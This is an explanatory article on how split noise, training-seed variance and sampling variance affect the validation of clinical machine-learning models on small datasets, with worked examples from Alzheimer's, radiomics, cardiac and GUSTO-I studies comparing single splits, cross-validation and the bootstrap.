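# Repeated random trials for validating machine-learning models on small clinical datasets

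## Where chance enters a model's score

Repeated random trials are a way to check a machine-learning model on a small dataset. Researchers train and test the model many times on the same dataset, with new random choices each time, and report the average score and its spread instead of a single result. The method matters most in clinical research, where a dataset may hold only a few dozen or a few hundred patients and the score from one run can be high or low by luck.

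A clinical prediction model estimates how likely a person is to have a disease from measurements such as age or blood markers. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model to fit people whose diagnoses are already known. Its score on those same people is a poor guide to how it will perform on new ones, because the model can also fit chance patterns in the training group, which is called overfitting. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, demonstrated this with the records of 20,207 trauma patients. They drew samples of different sizes, trained a model on each to predict death within 28 days, and scored it on the sample it was trained on. A model trained on all the records scored 0.815, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Models trained on small samples scored anywhere from 0.7 to just under 1, and their average score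 was far too high. Researchers therefore keep some people out of training and test the model on them.

With few people, that test is itself a gamble. Vos, van Eijk and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing machine learning for reproducible and explainable results*, worked with a dataset of 48 people: 14 with Alzheimer's disease and 34 healthy controls, with 23 variables for each person. The variables, which the field calls features, cover clinical observations, neuropsychological tests and blood markers. The data come from a hospital project in Vitoria, Spain. Besga, Chyzhyk and colleagues (2020), in *An Imaging and Blood Biomarkers Open Dataset on Alzheimer's Disease*, name the small sample as the main limitation of the project's data, and explain that recruiting elderly participants took several years. (An earlier analysis from the same project, Besga, Gonzalez and colleagues (2015), in *Discrimination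 between Alzheimer’s Disease and Late Onset Bipolar Disorder Using Multivariate Analysis*, had 26 controls and 37 people with Alzheimer's. Vos and colleagues do not explain why their groups differ.)

A common design is to train on 80% of the people and test on the other 20%. For this dataset, that means about 38 people for training and ten for testing. Each person in the test group accounts for ten percentage points of accuracy, so a single borderline case can change a model's score from 90% to 80%.

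### Three sources of chance

The hospital could have recruited a different 48 people from the same population, which would have produced a somewhat different model and a different score. This variation is called *sampling variance*. It includes variation in the people used to train the model and the people used to test it, as well as differences in diagnosis between people with identical measurements.

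*Split noise* is the variation in a model's score that comes only from how researchers divide people into training and test groups. There are about 6.5 billion ways to choose ten test people out of 48, and a random-number generator picks one of them. If the ten include the patients with the mildest symptoms, the score drops, even though the dataset and the algorithm are the same. The number of Alzheimer's patients in the test group also varies. A purely random ten will contain none about 2% of the time, and at most one about 13% of the time. Stratified splitting prevents this by keeping the proportion of patients roughly equal in both groups, but chance still decides which patients end up in the test group.

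Many algorithms also make random choices while they train. A neural network starts from random weights, and a random forest, the method Vos and colleagues used, resamples its training data, so training twice on the same 38 people can give two different models. *Seed variance* is the variation these random choices cause when the data and the split are fixed.

Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, treat a score as dependent on a dataset $D$, a split $\eta$ and an internal random state $\xi$. A published result from one run reflects a single draw of each. Shamsutdinova, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Size Calculations for Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, instead list irreducible error in the outcome, the choice of patients for development, randomness in model fitting and the choice of patients for validation. They do not count the split as a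 separate source, but it becomes one when a single dataset has to supply both groups of patients, as is usual in small clinical studies.

A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, but authors use "random seed" for quite different things, which makes the sources of chance easy to confuse. Vos and colleagues mean the number that starts the random forest's training, while Eve and colleagues mean a whole run with its own dataset, splits and random states. In the Python library scikit-learn, a parameter with the same name, random_state, controls both the tools that split data and the models that train on them, according to the *common pitfalls* chapter of its user guide. Readers therefore can't tell from a sentence such as "we repeated the analysis with 100 random seeds" whether the split changed, the training changed, or both.

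An example in the same chapter compares two random forests that differ only in how the code seeds their training, using the same five test sets from an artificial dataset. On one test set, one forest is 85% accurate and the other is 90% accurate. They tie on the remaining four.

Some methods have no seed variance. Logistic regression gives each variable a weight and converts the weighted sum into a probability, and a numerical routine called a solver finds the weights. According to the scikit-learn library's reference page, *sklearn.linear_model.LogisticRegression*, only the solvers sag, saga and liblinear use a seed. The default solver, lbfgs, does not, so 400 training runs on the same people all produce the same model.

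### Accuracy and AUC

Accuracy is the share of people whom the model classifies correctly. It needs a threshold, often a predicted probability of 0.5, above which the model's output counts as "Alzheimer's". It also needs a baseline, because a model that classified all 48 people as healthy would be right for 34 of them (71%). Chance affects accuracy more when the test includes fewer people. If a finished model is right for 90% of people in general, its accuracy has a standard deviation of about 9.5 percentage points on ten new people and about 4.3 on 48.

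Sensitivity is the share of people with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the model clears. A test group of ten would typically include three Alzheimer's patients, so sensitivity could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model ranks a random person with the condition above a random person without it, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. Collins and colleagues mostly call it the c statistic. It is calculated as the share of patient-control pairs that the model ranks correctly, with ties counting half. All 48 people give 14 × 34 = 476 pairs. Three patients and seven controls give only 21, and those 21 are not independent, since each patient appears in seven of them. If the model ranks one of the three patients below every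 control instead of above them all, AUC falls by a third of its range. AUC moves in smaller steps than accuracy on the same ten people, but it is not much less sensitive to a single odd case.

Neither number measures calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed outcomes. A model can rank all patients perfectly and still greatly overestimate each patient's risk.

### Ways of testing on 48 people

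With a single split, researchers train one model on about 38 people and test it on the other ten. Collins and colleagues advise against this for small datasets because it leaves too few people for either training or testing. They also warn that researchers who dislike the result may be tempted to keep re-splitting the data until they get a better one.

In *k-fold cross-validation*, researchers divide the people into *k* parts, usually five or ten, and test each part with a separate model trained on all the others. Dividing the 48 people into five parts puts nine or ten in each, so the procedure trains five models and tests every person exactly once. The final score is the average over the five parts. The method is old and takes little computation, but Eve and colleagues cite an analysis of 10,963 healthcare studies of machine learning, of which fewer than 14% reportedly used cross-validation.

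Each new random division of the data into five parts gives a new average score. *Repeated k-fold cross-validation* repeats this procedure with new divisions and averages the results. With five parts, a hundred repeats train 500 models and test each person 100 times.

*Monte Carlo cross-validation* draws many independent train-test splits, trains one model for each, and averages the scores. The number of splits does not depend on the size of the test group, and researchers can stop or continue at any point. Coverage is uneven after only a few splits. Five random splits with ten test people each leave about 15 of the 48 people untested on average, whereas five-fold cross-validation tests everyone.

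In the *bootstrap*, researchers draw 48 people with replacement from the original 48, so some appear more than once and only about 31 different people are included. They train a model on this sample, score it on both the sample and the original 48, and use the difference to estimate how much a score on training data overstates the model's performance. They average this difference over many samples and subtract it from the score of a model trained and tested on all 48. Collins and colleagues recommend at least 500 samples, which means training at least 501 models, including the original.

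With 48 people, *leave-one-subject-out validation* trains 48 models, each on 47 people, and tests each model on the person left out. Vos and colleagues list it separately from leave-one-out cross-validation, which omits one record at a time, but the two are the same when each person has a single record. AUC is calculated from pairs of positive and negative cases, so researchers have to pool the 48 predictions first.

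Unlike the other resampling schemes, leaving each person out once can split the data in only one way, so a second run uses the same 48 splits. Any change in the score therefore comes from the training seed. The 400-trial method of Vos and colleagues builds on this scheme by training up to 400 differently seeded forests for each person left out, or up to 19,200 forests for the 48 people.

### Random forests and the importance of features

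A random forest is a collection of decision trees. A decision tree sorts people through a series of yes-or-no tests, each on one variable. In the Alzheimer's data, a tree might first test FAST, the stage a clinician assigns to a person's everyday functioning, and then test the memory score of people above a certain stage. The tests continue until each final group consists mostly of patients or mostly of controls.

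Chance affects how each tree grows in two ways. First, the algorithm trains each tree on a different bootstrap sample of the people in the training set, drawn as described above. Second, at each branching point it chooses the split from only a random subset of the variables, by common default about the square root of their number, or four or five of the 23 here. The trees therefore tend to make different mistakes. The forest classifies a new person by the answer most trees give. Voting averages out some of the randomness, and more trees average out more of it, but a new training seed still produces a new set of trees.

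*Feature importance* measures how much a model relies on a variable, and researchers use it to rank variables and pick out candidate markers of disease. Random-forest software usually offers two versions. One adds up how much each variable reduces impurity, the mixing of patients and controls, at the splits where a tree uses it. This is usually measured as Gini impurity, which is $2p(1-p)$ for a group with a share $p$ of patients. All 48 people together, 14 patients and 34 controls, have an impurity of 0.41. If a split sends 13 patients and one control to one side, and one patient and 33 controls to the other, the weighted impurity of the two sides is 0.08, and the drop of 0.33 counts toward the variable's importance.

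The other built-in version is permutation importance. Each tree's bootstrap sample leaves out roughly a third of the people in the training set, called the out-of-bag group, so the tree can be tested on them. The software shuffles one variable's values among these people and records how much the tree's accuracy falls. A large fall means the tree depended on that variable.

Both versions describe a whole model, whereas SHAP and LIME start from a single prediction. SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017, takes the difference between one person's prediction and the model's average prediction and divides it among the variables. Suppose the average predicted risk is 0.29 and one woman's is 0.80. SHAP divides the difference of 0.51 into amounts for her FAST stage, her memory score and the other variables. Some amounts may be negative, but together they add up to exactly 0.51.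 Each variable's amount is its average effect on the prediction across all possible orders of adding the variables. LIME, from 2016, generates many slightly altered copies of one person's data, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted formula to the results. The weights describe how the model behaves for data close to that person's. LIME alters the copies at random, so it adds another random seed.

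Researchers often average the size of SHAP values over many people to rank features for the whole model. Built-in importance cannot be broken down into scores for each person. A forest trained on 47 people has one built-in ranking, which uses no measurements from the 48th person and so cannot explain that person's prediction. Vos and colleagues applied SHAP, LIME and the built-in measure to a single forest trained on breast cancer data. The scores differed widely, which they saw as a threat to trust in the model. Some of that disagreement would remain without any randomness, because the three methods measure different quantities.

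A feature ranking, like an accuracy score, depends on which people were recruited, how the data were split and which training seed was used. Repeating trials reduces only the noise from whichever of these changes between runs. Averaging over new splits reduces split noise but not sampling variance, which comes from who was recruited, as *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (2026) sets out formally. Eve and colleagues point out that retraining on one fixed split averages out only the randomness of training, so the error from testing on those particular people remains. How much a study gains from either kind of repetition depends on how large each source of noise is in real clinical data.

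## How much a single random split can change the result

Some difference between splits is unavoidable, and its size depends mostly on how many people are in the test group. Suppose a finished model classifies a share $p$ of all patients correctly. Each test patient contributes either a correct answer or an error, with variance $p(1-p)$, so the accuracy measured on $n$ independently chosen patients has a standard deviation of

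$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The table gives this noise in percentage points.

| Test patients | True accuracy 70% | True accuracy 80% | True accuracy 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14.5 | 12.6 | 9.5 |
| 70 | 5.5 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 500 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |

With ten test patients, a model that is right 80% of the time has a 12% chance of scoring 60% or less and an 11% chance of a perfect score. With 70 patients, about 95% of results fall between 71% and 89%. Halving the standard deviation of the measured accuracy requires four times as many test patients, so changing the split ratio does little for a small dataset. In a dataset of 48 people, testing on 30% instead of 20% adds four people to the test group and lowers the standard deviation from 12.6 points to 10.7, but leaves four fewer people for training.

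Sensitivity varies even more, because it is calculated only from patients who have the disease. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give a constructed example of 120 patients, 20 of whom have the condition. Without stratification, a test group of 18 might include only one of those 20. A model could then classify 17 of the 18 correctly, for an accuracy of 94.4%, and the test would still provide almost no information about its sensitivity. They therefore ask researchers to report the number of patients in each class as well as the split ratio. AUC is also unstable in small test groups. In *HUCSR-Net* (2026), a study of detecting blood clots in the lungs with about 17 patients in each test group, reclassifying one patient could shift AUC by three to five percentage points.

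### A thousand splits of the same brain scans

Researchers have directly measured how much results vary between random splits by dividing one clinical dataset many times. An early example, *Radiomics machine learning study with a small sample size* (An, Park and colleagues, 2021), used MRI scans from a hospital in Seoul. Radiomics turns a medical image into a long list of numbers describing features such as a tumour's shape and texture. The easier of the study's two tasks was to tell glioblastoma, a cancer that starts in the brain, from a tumour that had spread there from elsewhere. The harder task was to tell low-grade from high-grade meningioma, a tumour of the brain's lining. The researchers also made a smaller version of each dataset by randomly drawing half of the patients.

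For each of the four datasets, the researchers drew 1,000 stratified splits, with 70% of patients for training and 30% for testing. Within each training group, they used five-fold cross-validation to choose the number of features and the penalty strength in a LASSO model, a regression that can set the weights of less useful variables to zero. They then compared the cross-validated AUC with the AUC on the test group.

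| Task | Patients | Test AUC, mean (SD) | Gap between the two AUCs, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glioblastoma or metastasis | 167 | 0.928 (0.038) | 0.039 (0.032) |
| The same, half the patients | about 84 | 0.879 (0.072) | 0.079 (0.063) |
| Low- or high-grade meningioma | 258 | 0.799 (0.045) | 0.054 (0.041) |
| The same, half the patients | 129 | 0.697 (0.073) | 0.092 (0.071) |

The results of the most extreme splits were much further apart. One split of the 258 meningioma patients gave an AUC of 0.882 in cross-validation and 0.667 in testing, which most readers would take as a sign of severe overfitting. Another gave 0.709 in cross-validation and 0.911 in testing. Even on the easier task, the AUC for one split fell from 0.980 to 0.761. An and colleagues picked these splits out of 1,000 to show how bad a split can be, so the standard deviations are a better guide to what to expect in a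 typical study.

The researchers also trained simplified models on just two measurements, the tumour's sphericity and flatness, so they could plot every patient. In one split, a straight line separated the two grades fairly well in the training group (AUC 0.797), but many test patients fell on the wrong side of it (AUC 0.550). The two groups came from the same hospital, had the same proportion of high-grade tumours, and differed only by chance.

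How much of this spread comes from the small test groups, and how much from models that change with their training data? An approximation that James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published in 1982 gives a rough answer. For a true AUC of $A$, with $n_1$ test patients who have the condition and $n_0$ who do not, the standard deviation of the measured AUC is about

$$\sqrt{\frac{A(1-A)+(n_1-1)(Q_1-A^2)+(n_0-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_1 n_0}},$$

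where $Q_1 = A/(2-A)$ and $Q_2 = 2A^2/(1+A)$. The $Q$ terms account for the fact that each patient appears in many pairs. The meningioma test groups had about 29 high-grade and 49 low-grade patients, which gives 0.055 for an AUC of 0.80. That figure assumes new patients every time. Test groups drawn repeatedly from the same 258 people overlap, which reduces the expected spread by a factor of about $\sqrt{0.7}$, to 0.046. An and colleagues measured 0.045. For the half-size dataset, the same calculation gives 0.077, and they measured 0.073. Test-set noise alone is therefore enough to explain nearly all of the spread on the harder task.

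When An and colleagues halved the dataset, the average AUC fell from 0.799 to 0.697. Some drop is expected, because models trained on 90 patients should be worse than models trained on 180. But they drew only one half-size sample for each task, so part of the drop may reflect which patients were in that sample.

More careful validation within the training group did not solve the problem. An and colleagues tried three alternatives on the ten meningioma splits in which cross-validation had been most optimistic. The median gap was 0.184 with ordinary five-fold cross-validation, 0.187 with ten repeats of it, 0.166 with nested cross-validation (which tunes the model in an inner loop and scores it in an outer one), and 0.134 with a bootstrap. This is expected, because no analysis of the training group can show which patients ended up in the test group. Part of the bootstrap's advantage also comes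 from how the comparison was designed. Each bootstrap model was trained on only about 63% of the available patients, which tends to lower the scores, and An and colleagues had selected splits where the original estimate was too high.

### Single splits compared with cross-validation

In *Impact of train/test sample regimen on performance estimate stability of machine learning*, Singh, Pencina and colleagues (2021) asked how much of this variation other validation schemes would remove. Their main dataset had 681 patients with complete records from heart scans at Cedars-Sinai in Los Angeles, 54% of whom went on to need a procedure to restore blood flow. They ran each combination of four algorithms and five validation schemes with 100 different split seeds. They kept the random forest's training seed fixed, so the differences between runs come from the splits. The table shows the lowest and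 highest AUC in each set of 100 runs.

| Algorithm | 50/50 split | 70/30 split | Tenfold | Ten repeats of tenfold | Bootstrap, 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.739–0.833 | 0.726–0.853 | 0.783–0.802 | 0.791–0.797 | 0.778–0.783 |
| Gaussian naive Bayes | 0.721–0.815 | 0.687–0.850 | 0.750–0.771 | 0.760–0.767 | 0.761–0.766 |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 0.734–0.821 | 0.698–0.850 | 0.781–0.801 | 0.789–0.794 | 0.776–0.781 |
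| Random forest | 0.759–0.841 | 0.753–0.854 | 0.789–0.810 | 0.797–0.802 | 0.794–0.798 |

Using a single 70/30 split, one team could report an AUC of 0.85 for naive Bayes while another reported 0.75 for a random forest, even though every random forest result is higher than every naive Bayes result with ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation.

The 50/50 splits vary less than the 70/30 splits because they test on about 340 patients instead of 204. Tenfold cross-validation tests all 681, so no run can have an unusually easy or difficult test group. Its results still vary with how the patients are divided into ten parts, and averaging over ten divisions cuts the range to between a third and a quarter of its width. These narrow ranges do not include sampling variance, and the confidence intervals for tenfold cross-validation are about three times as wide as its ranges. A stable result can also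 be consistently too high or too low. For logistic regression, the bootstrap and repeated tenfold ranges do not overlap, probably because each bootstrap model trains on fewer distinct patients.

The second dataset had 2,691 patients, 19% of whom later had a major cardiac event. Logistic regression had an AUC between 0.756 and 0.834 with single 70/30 splits and between 0.792 and 0.795 with ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation. Although this dataset had four times as many patients as the first, the single-split range fell only from 0.127 to 0.078. One reason is that the number of patients with the outcome, which limits the precision of the AUC estimate, rose much less, from 373 to 522.

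Singh and colleagues also report that the best and worst runs differed significantly for single splits, in both datasets and for all four algorithms, but not for cross-validation or the bootstrap. This comparison exaggerates the evidence. Among 100 random draws from a bell curve, the highest and lowest are typically about five standard deviations apart. If a test treats them as two ordinary independent results, that gap is about 3.5 standard errors, and 2 is enough for significance. Overlapping test groups lower that figure somewhat, but almost any set of 100 random splits would still produce a significant difference. The test was also unlikely to find a difference between cross-validation runs, because it allows for the error of sampling new patients and every run used the same patients. The ranges in the table are still informative without the test.

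### When a better training score goes with a worse test score

Hou, Lo and colleagues began *Classification performance bias between training and test sets* (2024) with a puzzling result of their own. They had trained models to predict which women with ductal carcinoma in situ, the earliest stage of breast cancer, would be found at surgery to have invasive cancer. One model had an AUC of 0.63 in training and 0.71 in testing, although test scores are usually lower.

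A reanalysis of mammograms from 700 women, 114 of whom had invasive cancer, used 50 random splits (the paper's abstract gives 40). Each split put 400 women in the training group and 300 in the test group, with the same proportion of invasive cancers in both. Logistic regression on image features alone had a training AUC between 0.59 and 0.70 and a test AUC between 0.59 and 0.73, depending on the split. Each training AUC was already an average over 200 repeats of five-fold cross-validation, so repeating cross-validation within the training group did not remove the effect of which 400 women were in it.

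Splits with higher training scores had lower test scores, and the relationship was strong for all four sets of features that Hou and colleagues tried ($R^2$ between 0.74 and 0.80). This is expected because the 700 women include a fixed number of easy and difficult cases, and any easy case in the training group is missing from the test group. If the model's average score over all 700 women is about the same in every split, a training score 0.03 above average must come with a test score about 0.04 below average, because $400 \times 0.03 = 300 \times 0.04$. A gap between the two scores in one split is therefore weak evidence of overfitting, and a test score above the training score is weak evidence that a model generalises well.

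The pattern disappeared when Hou and colleagues used support vector machines, a more flexible type of model, although test AUC still ranged from 0.50 to 0.72. They suggest that overfitting may have added to the variation. The best-performing set of features also changed with the split, and the model they had preferred in their earlier study no longer performed best.

In a final experiment, they cross-validated models on 20 random groups of women, adding 100 women to each group at a time. The median AUC settled only once the groups had more than 500 women. *Artificial intelligence in the radiologic assessment of ductal carcinoma in situ* (2026), a systematic review, cites this work in its warning that datasets with fewer than 500 to 700 cases often give highly variable AUCs. However, the experiment can't support a general threshold, because all the groups came from the same 700 women. The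 groups overlapped more as they grew and were identical at 700, so the spread between their AUCs had to shrink to almost nothing, whatever the true uncertainty.

### Split sweeps from 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now try a few different splits alongside their main analysis, and the results still vary just as much from one split to another. Kucukakcali, Akbulut and Sarici (2026), in *Comparison of Internal Validation Strategies for Estimating Machine Learning Model Performance*, predicted death within a year for 165 people with liver cancer, 63 of whom died. They repeated the whole procedure, including tuning, on six stratified 80/20 splits. On test sets of 33 patients, a random forest's AUC ranged from 0.731 to 0.892, and two other tree-based methods varied even more. Hamou, Kernbach and colleagues (2026), in *Classification of recurrence status after surgical treatment of chronic subdural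 hemorrhage*, had 564 patients and tested on 142 of them. Over 20 splits with fixed model settings, AUC ranged from 0.640 to 0.804, with a mean of 0.707 and a standard deviation of 0.041.

These sweeps also show where the original split falls among the alternatives. Kucukakcali and colleagues first used split seed 42, a common choice among programmers, and it gave the highest AUC of the six seeds for all three methods. The random forest's AUC was 0.892 on that split, but 0.784 when they pooled the predictions from nested cross-validation. A reader who saw only the first split would have thought the model much better than it was. In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome* (2026), seed 42 again gave the highest AUC, this time of five seeds, though nested cross-validation kept the range to 0.681–0.726. Hamou and colleagues' original test AUC of 0.688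 was instead slightly below the average of their sweep, which supports their conclusion that the model was too weak for clinical use.

Are published splits luckier than average? Kotler, Bergamin and colleagues (2025), in *RadiomiX for Radiomics Analysis*, rebuilt four published radiomics models that their developers had each tested on a single split, and recalculated the results over ten splits. All four AUCs fell:

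| Dataset | Published AUC | AUC over ten splits |
|---|---|---|
| Large lung nodules | 0.83 | 0.783 |
| Small lung nodules | 0.78 | 0.748 |
| Metastatic breast cancer | 0.85 | 0.764 |
| Brain effects of liver disease | 0.82 | 0.755 |

If published splits were no luckier than others, each result would be about as likely to rise as to fall, and all four would fall about one time in 16. This suggests that the published splits were lucky, but four models is a small sample. Some of the drop may also come from differences in how Kotler and colleagues rebuilt the models. For the breast cancer dataset, where the drop was largest, they could not reproduce the model with the best published AUC and used the one with the best accuracy instead. Lucky splits could be published without any misconduct, since researchers are more likely to write up a promising result than a disappointing one.

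### The case for one held-out set

A single held-out test set still has advantages. It needs only one final training run, and anyone can check which patients were in it. If researchers don't use it until they have made every decision about the model, its results cannot influence those decisions. It also tests one specific model, whereas cross-validation tests several. Baygin and colleagues consider the design defensible when the test set is large, representative and untouched. In their view, an 80/20 split can be entirely adequate for 100,000 independent cases and unusable for 50 patients of whom five have the condition.

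Researchers can also choose the test set by date or hospital. This is a harder test than a random split, because the patients come from a later period or from a hospital that is not in the training data.

Collins and colleagues reply that randomly splitting a small dataset leaves too little data for either training or testing. They showed this by drawing 500 samples of each size from the same trauma records as before and splitting each one 70/30, so a sample of 200 patients left 140 for training and 60 for testing. In small samples, the test AUC varied widely and was on average lower than that of a model trained on all the records. It varied even more with a 90/10 split. Training on the whole sample and correcting the AUC with a bootstrap gave the estimate closest to the true value. In very large samples, splitting no longer caused this problem, but it was also unnecessary because the AUC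 on the training data was already accurate.

Collins and colleagues also object to splitting by date or hospital while a model is being developed. If researchers train on the older patients, the model may reflect outdated care. If they train on the newer ones, the test measures only how well the model would have worked in the past. For data from several hospitals or regions, Collins and colleagues recommend leaving out each one in turn and then training the final model on all the patients. The developers of a COVID-19 model did this with 74,944 patients in nine UK regions and found AUCs between 0.75 and 0.77 in every region. This is not possible with data from a single hospital, such as the Alzheimer's dataset of 48 people.

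Keeping a held-out set untouched is also difficult, because researchers often use those patients to tune the model. Buturović (2026), in *On Cross-Validation for Hyperparameter Optimization of Deep Learning Image Classifiers*, measured the effect of this with chest X-rays and photographs of skin lesions. He tried 50 configurations of an image classifier on small training pools and picked the one with the best validation score. He then retrained it on the whole pool and compared that validation score with the retrained model's AUC on thousands of separate images. With a pool of 100 images, a fixed 80/20 split left 20 for validation, and the resulting score was about 0.11 further from the test AUC than the score from five-fold cross-validation. With 3,000 images, the difference was between 0.01 and 0.02.

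Drawing a new random split for each configuration was usually worse than keeping one fixed split, probably because choosing the best of 50 scores then also favors an easy split. Cross-validation required five times as many training runs, and the final models it selected were generally no better on the test images, but it estimated their performance more accurately.

Collins and colleagues accept a split when a model takes too much computation to retrain many times, or when privacy rules prevent researchers from combining two datasets. Even then, they want a single split with two very large parts. Computing time is rarely an obstacle for small clinical datasets, since even ten repeats of tenfold cross-validation took Singh and colleagues less than half a minute for a random forest on the Cedars-Sinai data.

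## How much retraining changes one patient's prediction

Retraining a model with a different random seed changes individual patients' predicted risks as well as the model's overall score. In *Instability in clinical risk stratification models*, Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues (2022) trained one deep-learning model several times on identical data, and the runs ranked the high-risk patients in significantly different orders. The order matters when a clinic can offer extra care only to the patients at the top of the list.

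Average scores can hide these changes. Suppose doctors treat anyone with a predicted risk of at least 53%, and two patients each have a true risk of 45%. One training run predicts 50% for the first patient and 56% for the second, and the next run reverses the two numbers. A different patient now gets the treatment, but the model's expected accuracy is the same. If only one patient's classification changes, from healthy to ill, the chance of being right about that patient falls from 55% to 45%, which lowers the expected accuracy on a test group of 10,000 by only 0.001 percentage points.

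### Two measures for a single patient

In *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, Miller and Blume (2026) retrained each of their models 100 times and recorded every patient's predicted risk each time. They summarise each patient's 100 predictions with two numbers.

The first is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the predictions, which they call the empirical prediction interval width. If those percentiles are 38% and 52%, the width is 14 percentage points.

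The second is the decision flip rate, the share of all pairs of retrainings that put the patient on opposite sides of a treatment threshold. If $k$ of $B$ retrainings predict a risk at or above the threshold, the flip rate is

$$\frac{2k(B-k)}{B(B-1)}.$$

For a patient who is above the threshold in 30 of 100 retrainings, the disagreement rate is $2 \times 30 \times 70 / (100 \times 99) = 0.42$. Two hospitals that each trained the model once on the same data would disagree about this patient 42% of the time. With 100 retrainings, the highest possible rate is 0.505, which occurs when the patient is above the threshold in half of them.

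Neither the width nor the flip rate measures whether the predictions are right. Both are zero if all 100 retrainings give a healthy person a predicted risk of 90%.

### New seeds compared with new patients

Miller and Blume first used simulated data, for which they knew each patient's true risk. Three of each patient's five variables affected the outcome, and the other two were noise. About half the patients had the outcome, and the decision threshold was about 53%. They trained the models on 500 or 5,000 patients and tested them on a fixed group of 10,000 others.

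They compared five models. Two were the same simple logistic regression, one fitted with L-BFGS, which needs no seed, and the other with stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the model after each small random batch of patients. A third regression, also fitted with L-BFGS, added polynomial terms so that it could fit curves. The last two were neural networks trained by stochastic gradient descent. One had a single hidden layer and 281 adjustable numbers, and the other had two hidden layers and 33,841.

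Miller and Blume retrained each model 100 times on one fixed group of patients, changing only the seed, and 100 times on newly drawn groups. The table gives the average width, in percentage points, for test patients with a true risk between 40% and 50%.

| Model | 500 patients, new seeds | 500 patients, redrawn | 5,000 patients, new seeds | 5,000 patients, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L-BFGS | 0 | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 |
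| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 8.3 | 24.0 | 10.5 | 11.4 |
| Polynomial logistic regression, L-BFGS | 0 | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 10.7 | 38.9 | 6.9 | 12.8 |
| Neural network, two hidden layers | 13.7 | 49.1 | 9.3 | 15.4 |

Average scores barely reflected this variation. With the same 500 patients and 100 different seeds, the two-layer network's accuracy averaged 73.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. When the patients changed as well, accuracy averaged 73.0% with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, even though the predicted risk of a typical patient in this group varied over almost half the scale. All five models had an accuracy between 72% and 75% in every condition.

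The flip rates for the same patients follow a similar pattern:

| Model | 500 patients, new seeds | 500 patients, redrawn | 5,000 patients, new seeds | 5,000 patients, redrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L-BFGS | 0 | 0.304 | 0 | 0.104 |
| Logistic regression, gradient descent | 0.059 | 0.275 | 0.101 | 0.130 |
| Polynomial logistic regression, L-BFGS | 0 | 0.390 | 0 | 0.168 |
| Neural network, one hidden layer | 0.076 | 0.369 | 0.050 | 0.140 |
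| Neural network, two hidden layers | 0.062 | 0.398 | 0.069 | 0.155 |

Miller and Blume's results only partly support their conclusion that, for neural networks, seeds alone can cause variation "comparable" to drawing a new training set. With 500 patients, drawing new patients produced widths about 3.6 times as large as changing the seed did, and flip rates five to six times as large. With 5,000 patients, the networks' widths were only 1.7 to 1.9 times as large.

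In a small dataset, averaging over training seeds leaves nearly all of the uncertainty about a patient's risk. Suppose that the runs on redrawn patients also contain the seed noise, and that the two kinds of noise are independent. Their variances then add, so removing all the seed noise would reduce the width for the two-layer network from 49.1 points to about $\sqrt{49.1^2 - 13.7^2} = 47.1$. With 5,000 patients, the same calculation reduces it from 15.4 to 12.3. Miller and Blume did not test datasets as small as the 48 people in the Alzheimer's study, and their seed results for each sample size come from one fixed training group, so another group of 500 might give somewhat different widths.

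### The heart-attack data

Miller and Blume repeated the experiment with patients from GUSTO-I, a 1993 trial that compared clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks. The models predicted death within 30 days, which happened to 7% of the patients. The treatment threshold was also about 7%. Average scores are particularly uninformative here because a model that predicted survival for everyone would be about 93% accurate.

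A neural network with 34,381 parameters again gave much less stable risks than logistic regression, whether the seed or the patients changed. The variation was largest among the patients with the highest predicted risks. Many of them were so far above the 7% threshold that the variation did not affect their classification. For example, a patient whose predicted risk moves between 30% and 50% stays above the threshold. Such a change could still matter to a doctor telling the patient how likely they are to survive.

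### The multiverse of models

Retraining on new patients changes the predictions much more than retraining with new seeds because of sampling variance. In *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023) describe this variance as a multiverse of all the models that the same methods would have produced from other samples of the same size. The smaller the sample, the more these models' predictions for the same patient differ.

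Researchers can use the bootstrap to estimate how much a patient's predicted risk would vary if the model were developed on different groups of patients, without recruiting those groups. They repeat every step of model development on each bootstrap sample and use the resulting model to predict the risk of each original patient. Riley and colleagues recommend at least 200 repeats. For each patient, researchers then average the absolute differences between the repeated predictions and the original one.

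They showed this on the GUSTO-I data with a LASSO logistic regression on eight variables, first for all patients and then for a random 500 of them.

| | All patients | Random subset |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 40,830 | 500 |
| Deaths | 2,851 | 35 |
| AUC of the original model | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| Average difference per patient, in percentage points | 0.28 | 2.3 |
| Largest average difference for any patient | 2.7 | 14 |
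| Range of predictions for a patient with an original risk of 20% | 15–25% | about 0–80% |

The model trained on 500 patients had a slightly higher AUC than the model trained on 40,830. Its AUC was also fairly stable, with 95% of the bootstrap models scoring between 0.77 and 0.82. Riley and colleagues explain that AUC summarises all the patients, so it is less affected by instability in individual predictions. But with a treatment threshold of 10%, some patients whose original predicted risk was 20% had a 15–20% chance of falling below the threshold in another model. This corresponds to a flip rate of about 0.26 to 0.32 in Miller and Blume's terms.

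Changing the training seed explores only a small part of this multiverse, because every retraining uses the same 500 patients and the same 35 deaths. If, by chance, unusually many of the patients who died had low blood pressure, every seed would produce a model that overstates the danger of low blood pressure. Averaging the models would reduce the variation between seeds but would not correct this error.

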